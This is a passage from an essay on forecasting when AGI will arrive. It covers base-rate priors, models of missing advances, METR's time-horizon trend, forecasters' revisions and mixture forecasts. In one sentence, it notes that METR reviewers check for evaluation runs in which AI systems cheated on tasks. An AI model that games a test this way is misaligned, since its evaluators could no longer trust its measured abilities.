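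Forecasters have to estimate the wait for an unidentified advance from other projects. Davidson listed eleven major scientific and technological achievements, which had taken a median of 75 years. He also considered how rarely inventions transform work and society, and noted that a well-known mathematical conjecture has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. He considered these comparisons weak, but used them to put the probability of success in the first year between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure.

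If the first-year probability is 1/M and n years have failed, the chance in the following year is 1/(M + n) in the version he preferred. The chance within the next t years is

t / (M + n + t − 1)

Davidson counted 64 years without AGI through the end of 2020 and estimated the chance that it would arrive by the end of 2036. Laplace's rule, the case where M = 2, gives 16/81, or 20%. Setting M = 300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%.

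Davidson also tried two other definitions of a trial. His central estimate rose to 8% when he counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, and to 15% when he instead counted each 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. He combined all three definitions, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

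That number is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems could do. He asked how likely someone should think AGI was if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard each year only how much work and compute the field had used, and that AGI had not arrived. He expected people to adjust the answer for everything else they knew. By the same calculation, someone who ruled out AGI before the end of 2025 should have given it a 4.6% chance of arriving by 2036, but few forecasters in 2026 would ignore the past five years of language models.

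His analysis of failure holds up better. Decades without AGI barely change the forecast of someone who was pessimistic from the start, though people sometimes argue that they show AGI must still be far away. With M = 1,000, the chance of success in the first 16 years is 16/1,015, or 1.6%. After 64 years of failure, the chance in the next 16 is 16/1,079, or 1.5%. The failures matter much more to an initial optimist, whose estimate under Laplace's rule falls from 94% to 20%.

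A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objects that AGI research had no clear first trial whose chance of success anyone could estimate. The objection has some force, because Davidson's result depends mostly on that chance. But a forecaster who uses Laplace's rule also assumes a value for it, 50%, which is much harder to defend than Davidson's 1 in 300.

### If AGI needs several advances

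In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen writes that he would start with a mixture of Erlang distributions to model the wait for the missing advances. An *Erlang distribution* describes the total wait for k events that happen one after another, when each has the same average wait and a chance of arriving that stays constant over time. Nobody knows how many advances are missing, so the mixture averages distributions with different values of k.

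Let m be the average wait for one advance and x = t/m the number of advances that a forecaster should expect on average in t years. The probability that no advance arrives in that time is e^(−x), the probability of exactly one is x × e^(−x), and the probability of exactly two is (x²/2) × e^(−x). AGI remains out of reach as long as fewer than k have arrived, so

P(all k within t) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

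With an average of five years per advance, x is 2 for a ten-year period and e^(−2) is 0.1353. Then:

- for one advance, 1 − 0.1353 = 86%
- for two, 1 − 0.1353 × (1 + 2) = 59%
- for four, 1 − 0.1353 × (1 + 2 + 2 + 1.333) = 14%

The same formula gives the other entries below. The last row is a mixture that treats one, two, three and four missing advances as equally likely.

| Advances needed | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
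|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 91% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 76% |
| 4 | 2% | 14% | 57% |
| Equal mixture | 25% | 48% | 80% |

Five years is close to the average gap between Alexander's landmarks since 2010. Including the gap from 1967 to 2010 raises the average to about fourteen years and lowers the ten-year chances to 50% for one advance, 16% for two and less than 1% for four. At that pace, the median date for the fourth advance is about 2078, close to Benson-Tilsen's own median of 2075. But he doesn't say how he would set the numbers, and he writes that he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires.

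Uncertainty about the pace spreads the distribution further. If the average wait per advance is equally likely to be two and a half years or ten, rather than fixed at five, the chance of four advances within ten years is 29% instead of 14%, because a fast pace makes a large difference when many advances are missing. The chance of a single advance falls slightly, from 86% to 81%. A forecaster who fixes the pace at five years will therefore be overconfident, however many advances they think are missing.

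Davidson also tried models in which AGI required several separate achievements, and his estimates rose slightly. With a first-year probability of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 went from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. He kept the chance of success within the first hundred years the same and assumed only that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020, so in the model with a hundred, the other ninety-nine could already have been complete. The drop from 86% to 14% in the Erlang calculation depends on knowing how many advances remain, which is harder to know than how many AGI needs in total.

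### Parallel searches

The Erlang formula assumes that each search begins when the previous one ends. That is reasonable if researchers can't see the next problem until they have solved the current one, which Benson-Tilsen thinks is often the case with deep insights. But if different groups can look for a better memory and a better way of learning at the same time, the wait for AGI lasts only as long as the slower of the two searches.

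If k independent searches start together and have the same average wait, the chance that all succeed within time t is (1 − e^(−x))^k, where x is t divided by the average wait. With an average wait of five years, the chance of completing two advances within ten years is 75%, and the chance of completing four is 56%. If each search can start only after the previous one succeeds, those chances fall to 59% and 14%. The order in which problems become solvable can therefore matter as much as the number of problems.

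The advantage depends on having enough researchers for every search at once. If the same people divide their time among four problems and move to the remaining ones whenever they solve one, the overall rate of discovery stays constant and the Erlang formula applies again. There may also be several routes to AGI, which would shorten the wait because only the fastest would have to succeed. Davidson left such alternatives for later work.

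### Harder ideas and more researchers

Researchers may have found the easiest ideas first, which would make the next one slower to find than the last. Alexander replies that fields also attract more researchers over time, and that the two effects roughly cancel. In support of this, Davidson cites economic research showing that during the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. This also implies that progress would slow if the number of researchers stopped growing.

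AI has attracted researchers unusually quickly. Davidson took 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research and development from 1930 to 2014, as normal. Papers on AI had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades. If every 1% increase in total research effort has the same chance of producing AGI, a field growing at 11.4% gets about two and a half times as many chances a year as one growing at 4.3%.

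Assuming that every researcher-year has the same chance of producing AGI gives a much earlier date. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* applies Gott's argument to people instead of years. If the number of people interested in AGI grows exponentially, most of them live near the end of the wait, and the median time left is one doubling. At 11% growth, a doubling takes less than seven years, whereas counting calendar years since 1956 gives a median of about seventy. Davidson's report avoids this result by measuring research in percentage increases, so each further researcher-year counts for less, as it would if ideas were getting harder to find.

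Benson-Tilsen proposes stretching his Erlang distributions according to how many people do original research, a number he says he can't predict. In his view, many new researchers think alike or work on scaling and varying existing ideas, so a headcount overstates the growth in original research. The estimate also depends on how much AI assistance speeds up discovery. Alexander expects a large speedup, while Benson-Tilsen doubts that AI would even double the pace.

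If the pace of progress doubles every five years, the next ten years will contain as much progress as 21.6 years at today's pace, and if it halves every five years, they will contain the equivalent of 5.4 years. If the starting pace is one advance every five years, the chances of finding all the missing advances in sequence within ten years are as follows.

| Advances needed | Pace halves every five years | Steady pace | Pace doubles every five years |
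|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 86% | 99% |
| 2 | 29% | 59% | 93% |
| 4 | 2% | 14% | 63% |

A forecaster who expects to need only one more advance can be fairly confident without deciding how much AI will help with the research. If four advances are missing, that question matters more than anything else in the model. Alexander calls Lindy's law a useful upper bound on the wait because he thinks the pace of advances will rise, but it isn't an upper bound if ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

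### From discovery to full scale

These methods estimate when someone will find an advance. AGI would come later, after developers had scaled the advance. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks a new paradigm would need much less time, because most of those five years went into scaling up and the companies now have the hardware. If someone invented the new paradigm in 2030, a leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

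The time it takes to scale an advance makes a noticeable difference over short periods. On Alexander's nine-year version of Lindy's law, the chance of an advance within ten years is 53%. The chance that developers will also have fully scaled it by then is 50% if scaling takes one year (9/18) and 36% if it takes five (5/14).

Alexander's own list contains some evidence for his view. It dates multilayer networks to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010, and researchers spent much of that gap waiting for data and faster computers. A similar idea today would not have to wait for the hardware. But developers spent part of the transformer's early years learning how to use it. Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, for instance, stood for two years before anyone corrected it. Developers would still have to work out scaling laws and training methods for a new paradigm,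 though existing data centres would speed up the experiments.

A laboratory also has to decide that an idea is worth the compute. Alexander expects laboratories to avoid risky new paradigms while language models keep improving. If progress stalls, he predicts a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have. Large budgets would help, since a strong method is easier to recognise at large scale. But in the earlier invented example, a laboratory had to try six general-looking methods for a better than even chance that one would scale. Six large training runs could take longer than a few months unless the laboratory ran them at the same time.

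The delay also matters more when AGI needs several advances. It occurs only once if researchers can look for all the advances before scaling any, but it occurs once per advance if they discover what a method lacks only after scaling it. If each discovery takes five years on average and scaling takes two, the chance of finding and scaling two advances within ten years is 48% with a single delay at the end and 34% with a delay after each. For four advances, the chance is 8% with one delay and below 0.1% with four, because scaling takes up eight of the ten years.

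## Extrapolating overall trends, and how past forecasts have fared

Many forecasters measure how quickly AI has improved overall, extend the trend, and work out when it will reach the level they associate with AGI, rather than counting the advances still missing. Past trends already include the effects of advances that nobody foresaw, so forecasters who extend them are assuming that such advances will keep arriving at about the same pace, with good years and bad years canceling out.

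### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An AI system's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the procedure. It hires people with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, times them on each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. Each AI system then tries every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the system cheated, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

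P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that H is eight hours and b is 1. The system then succeeds 80% of the time when t/H is 0.25, so its *80% time horizon* is two hours. Plotting the horizons of successive models against their release dates gives a doubling time.

A model's horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do any job that takes a person two hours. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so METR compares an eight-hour task with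 a day's work by a new freelancer, not by an employee who already knows the project.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the doubling time of AI time horizons at seven months since 2019, possibly falling to four in 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which has longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

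Suppose an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 20 months from November 2026, until July 2028. At seven months per doubling, it would take 39 months, until early 2030.

An error in the starting value matters less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for mistakes in timing people. A systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If today's horizon were 2.3 times shorter, the faster trend would reach a horizon of one working year only about four months later.

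The longest horizons are hard to measure because METR has few very long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in March 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Two months later, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain some of the fast growth in earlier models' time horizons, but it can't explain why later models' horizons kept doubling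 quickly, because those models were already past 30 minutes.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project originally used METR's trend to decide when its model would produce an Automated Coder. The model tracks *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, and works roughly as follows:

1. It projects effective compute from the growth of computing power and research labour.
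2. It estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.
3. It raises the pace of progress as AI takes over more coding and research.
4. It repeats the calculation with many plausible values for the uncertain inputs, which gives a distribution of dates.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought a coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

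A plain extrapolation shows how much these changes matter. According to Todd, the 80% horizon reached three hours that month. Getting from there to three working years takes 11 doublings, or 60 months at the old rate, which gives April 2031. Getting to one working year takes 9.4 doublings, or 38 months at the new rate, which gives mid-2029. The forecasting model's own dates are earlier because it includes a speedup in research from AI. Six to nine months of the change in the plain extrapolation comes from lowering the requirement, which was a personal judgement about one model.

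Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In their simplest calculation, they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

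The starting value matters more. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, while starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

All three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the projected growth of effective compute comes from the same model in each case, so the agreement doesn't test that part of the forecast.

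### The November revision

The pace of progress soon surprised the forecasters. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

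In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

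Among the model runs that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These dates depend heavily on one uncertain estimate, and outsiders can't examine most of the evidence for it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what doubling the growth of effective compute would require. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. If better methods supply half of that growth, they must improve three times as fast to double it while training compute grows as before (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Finding better methods requires both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones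 faster. Cotra roughly guesses that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers tenfold, while staff informally report a factor of 12.

### Conflicting accounts from the companies

Google DeepMind reported no such acceleration. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) describes a steady rise in the company's internal capability index, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in November Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

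Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outside estimates have usually been too high. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

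Kaplan's account is compatible with steady progress at Google, because a steady trend can come mostly from better methods. Compute can still be important under this account, since researchers may need a lot of it to find a method that trains models with little. But DeepMind's steady index conflicts with METR's estimate for Anthropic. Anthropic may be getting more help from AI than Google is, or METR's estimate may be too high.

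### Whether unforeseen advances average out

If Kaplan is right, most of the trend comes from improvements in method, many of which forecasters could not have named beforehand. Forecasters can still safely extend the trend if there are many such improvements and each contributes little. If an average of a hundred equally valuable advances arrive every four years, independently of one another, the number typically varies by about 10 (the square root of 100), so progress usually stays close to the trend. If an average of only two large advances arrive in that time, the number typically varies by about 1.4, and there is about a 14% chance that none arrives (e^−2).

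The record contains evidence of both large advances and steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gains up to 2023 to two changes, though their figures depend on extrapolation. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began rising faster around when reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that the acceleration might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Greenblatt, however, observed that much larger training runs and far more reinforcement learning produced no very large jumps in the first part of 2025. Developers may take years to exploit a large advance, which would smooth out its effect.

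Several advances can also show up in the data at once. In November METR pointed to a recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman has said that one of its new models combined two years of research. If gw is right, the fast stretch partly makes up for a slow one, and a forecaster who extends it will overestimate future progress. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that METR should have considered it.

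Averaging is also less reliable when the same shortage slows everything. Suppose training compute and the gain from better methods each double twice a year, so effective compute doubles four times a year. If AGI needs twelve more doublings, it is three years away. If compute growth falls by half and methods keep improving as before, AGI takes four years. If slower compute growth also halves the rate at which methods improve, AGI takes six. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) forecasts slower growth in both training compute and human research labour, before allowing for any help from AI.

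### Whether the trend leads to AGI

AI performance on checkable tasks could keep improving for years without producing AGI. In METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a good test is part of AI research, so the models' failure at it is a problem for forecasts in which AI soon takes over that research.

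Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the horizons he inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the internal horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would lag the benchmark-based one by about a year and a half, which would make little difference to a forecast for 2050.

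But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If that continues, the lag will keep growing. Four months is a short record, though, and Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both.

### Early predictions and researcher surveys

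In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the inventors of the General Problem Solver, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He and Allen Newell had earlier predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. Simon had seen some impressive programs but had no long record of measured progress to extrapolate from, so his failure is a better argument against trusting a promising method than against extending a trend.

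The 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and her colleagues at first looked remarkably accurate. It asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts six that they dated too early and six too late, with only one clearly outside their 90% intervals. When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, the researchers dated nine milestones too late and none too early. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. ChatGPT met five more within about three months, although the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

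Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. Someone who always answers "six years" looks accurate if asked six years before the event, but not if asked three months before. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for a typical milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had simply repeated the same number of years.

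The wording of the question affected forecasts in 2016, as it did in 2023. The median forecast in 2016 was 2061 for machines that could do every task and 2138 for machines that could do every occupation. People who answer nearly the same question so differently probably have no settled forecast.

Experienced forecasters may find AI hard as well. Alexander cites an analysis in which predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus beat Laplace's rule by an average of 1.25 points across 1,373 questions, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. The AI questions may simply have been harder.

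### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by several groups, and by himself, with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, because what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen months.

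| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
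| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had given a 7% chance of the mathematical result by the end of 2027. He attributes many of his errors to the acceleration that began in 2024. He didn't know whether it would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Extending the new trend would have been more accurate. Cotra hedged similarly in January 2026, when she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By November the best models had reached roughly 40 hours.

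Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by August the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70% to 90%.

### From 18 months to several decades

The recent record favours trend extrapolation over researchers' intuition for forecasts of a year or two, but it gives much less support to extrapolating decades ahead. Most of the questions Todd scored concern the same burst of progress in mathematics and programming, so forecasting them correctly is closer to one success than to many independent ones. A forecaster who happened to choose the faster trend would have done well on nearly all of them.

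Differences in pace also compound. If two horizons start at the same length, and one doubles every 3.6 months while the other doubles every seven, the first will be about five times as long after 18 months and about 75,000 times as long after ten years. Growth in spending on compute must eventually slow, since no industry can outgrow the rest of the economy forever. An 18-month test gives little evidence about when that will happen or whether better methods will compensate.

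The same record does not support late dates. Todd made his own formal forecasts for a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also publishes the AGI forecasts of experts and superforecasters. As a crude correction, if the institute's experts expect progress at half the true pace, their 24-year wait for AGI shrinks to 12 years, which moves their median from 2050 to 2038. But errors about test scores may not carry over to broad professional work, and forecasters were about right that AI would not yet have much effect on jobs.

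### Current dates and their definitions

The forecasts below use different milestones and conditions. The dates are medians unless the table gives a probability or a deadline.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
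| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, June 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, June 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
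| Grace and colleagues' survey, October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every occupation | 2116 |

Definitions account for much of the spread in dates within the institute's panel, whose experts expect AI to complete day-long software tasks twenty years before AGI. The choice of milestone matters much less to the AI Futures Project, which expects AI researchers to improve AI so quickly that later milestones soon follow earlier ones. The project sees a substantial chance that AI will surpass top experts at nearly everything within about a year of November 2026.

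Different definitions don't explain why these two groups disagree. The AI Futures Project's most demanding milestone requires AI to surpass top experts, while the panel's AGI has to beat only 90th-percentile professionals, yet the AI Futures Project expects its harder milestone sooner. The panel's limits on cost and availability, and the AI Futures Project's assumption that nobody deliberately slows progress, might account for a few years of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from different expectations about how much AI will speed up its own development. METR estimated that this effect was large at Anthropic, but in October Google DeepMind had not seen it in its own index.

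## Combining the scenarios into one forecast and updating it

A forecaster who doesn't know whether AGI needs a new advance can still produce a timeline. They estimate when AGI would arrive if current methods are enough, if one advance is missing, and if several are, then average the three estimates, weighting each by how likely they think that case is. Statisticians call the result a *mixture*.

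### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. AGI here means AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work.

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of AGI within ten years | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| One more advance needed | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.210 |
| Several advances needed | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.038 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.61 |

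The first scenario's chance is below 100% because a chip shortage or a government ban could still cause a delay. The 0.60 lies between two earlier results for a single missing advance, 53% from Lindy's law and 86% from an average wait of five years. The 0.15 is roughly the chance of finding four advances in sequence if each takes five years on average.

Someone who agrees with every number in the third column but prefers weights of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40 gets 48% (0.18 + 0.24 + 0.06). In the original forecast, moving ten points of weight from the first scenario to the last lowers the total by 7.5 points, while doubling the last scenario's chance, from 0.15 to 0.30, raises it by less than four. Most of the argument should therefore be about the weights.

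Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Bio Anchors*, was an earlier mixture. It compared projected compute with several biology-based estimates of how much AGI might require. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of AGI around 2052. The component based on the computation done by evolution reached 50% around 2090, and all the others did by 2060. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with predicting the current boom but considers its headline date no longer plausible. Most dates now under discussion fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Later dates come from people who expect the current paradigm to fail, and who would therefore put most of their weight on the last two rows of the example.

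### Why the mixture has an early peak and a long tail

To turn the ten-year figures into a full timeline, suppose that within each scenario AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year that it hasn't yet arrived. Then

P(no AGI within t years) = 0.40 × 0.1^(t/10) + 0.35 × 0.4^(t/10) + 0.25 × 0.85^(t/10)

| | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
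| Current methods suffice | 68% | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
| One more advance needed | 37% | 60% | 84% | 99% |
| Several advances needed | 8% | 15% | 28% | 56% |
| Mixture | 42% | 61% | 76% | 89% |

The first scenario supplies most of the early probability, and the last supplies nearly all of the tail. The chance that AGI arrives is about 12% in the first year, about 3% in the tenth, and about 0.5% in the thirtieth. Assuming a steady yearly chance probably puts the peak too early, since nobody is likely to find and scale several advances in one year. A more realistic curve would rise for a few years before falling.

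The median is a little under seven years, or 2033, but there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives within ten months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 57 years. A single scenario with the same median and a constant yearly chance of AGI would give a 0.6% chance of waiting more than fifty years, compared with 11% for the mixture, so reporting only the median would hide this difference.

### Updating after a year

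When new evidence arrives, the forecaster updates the weights by Bayes' rule. This means multiplying each scenario's weight by the probability of the evidence in that scenario, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. For example, a year of progress on trend might have a probability of 0.9 if current methods suffice, 0.6 if one advance is missing and 0.5 if several are. The last two probabilities are fairly high because existing methods could improve for years before reaching their limits.

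After a year on trend, the products are 0.36, 0.21 and 0.125, and they total 0.695. Dividing each product by that total gives the new weights. If the year must either stay on trend or stall, the probabilities of a stall under the three scenarios are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5.

| | Starting weight | After a year on trend | After a stalled year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
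| One more advance needed | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Several advances needed | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Chance of AGI within ten years | 61% | 67% | 45% |

The bottom row keeps each scenario's ten-year chance fixed. The stall moves the forecast further because it is more surprising. The average of 67% and 45%, weighted by the chances of the two outcomes (69.5% and 30.5%), is again 61%. A forecaster who expects next year's news to raise their estimate should therefore have raised it already.

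The passing of a year without AGI is also evidence. If the chance of AGI is the same every year within each scenario, the probability of a year without it is 79% in the first scenario and 98% in the last. Including this evidence lowers the figure after a year on trend from 67% to 65%. The effect is much larger over longer periods. After ten years without AGI, and with no other evidence, the weight on current methods would fall from 0.40 to 0.10, and the chance of AGI in the following ten years would be 39%. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, Ord similarly suggests that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, improving today's algorithms may not be enough.

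How much a year on trend changes the forecast depends on how soon a missing advance would show up in the trend. Someone who thinks it would not show up for many years might use probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. A year on trend then raises their forecast by only one point, to 62%. They can accept every new benchmark result and still reasonably change their forecast very little.

The opposite mistake is to count the same evidence repeatedly. Ten benchmarks may all be rising because of one improvement in training for mathematics and programming. If a forecaster treats them as ten independent years of on-trend progress, the weight on current methods jumps to 0.98.

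### Which observations separate the scenarios

An observation is useful to the extent that its probability differs between the scenarios. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, the podcast host Rob Wiblin sorted the year's evidence by whether it had surprised him. Useful AI agents, soaring revenue and three other developments made him expect AGI sooner, while poor performance on messy real-world tasks made him expect it later. Overall, his timeline shortened by about a year. He put METR's time-horizon trend in a separate group because it had progressed as he expected. But expected evidence can still be informative. In the example, the forecaster who believes in current methods expects a year on trend, and such a year still favours their view because it is less likely under the other scenarios.

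Further success in mathematics and programming would be weak evidence for one scenario over another, because progress on tasks with checkable answers is likely even if an important ability is missing. Wiblin's figure that Claude wrote 80% of the code Anthropic merged is also weak evidence, since writing code is only part of AI research. On OpenAI's GDPval, AI graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. This is impressive, but GDPval consists of professional tasks with clear instructions, so someone had already turned the job into a well-defined task.

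Work with slow and ambiguous feedback is more informative. Andon Labs put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café couldn't cook. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. If businesses like these began to compete successfully with human-run ones, that would be strong evidence for current methods. Their losses are much weaker evidence against those methods, because most new cafés run by people also fail. Giving human managers the same premises and budget would make the comparison fairer.

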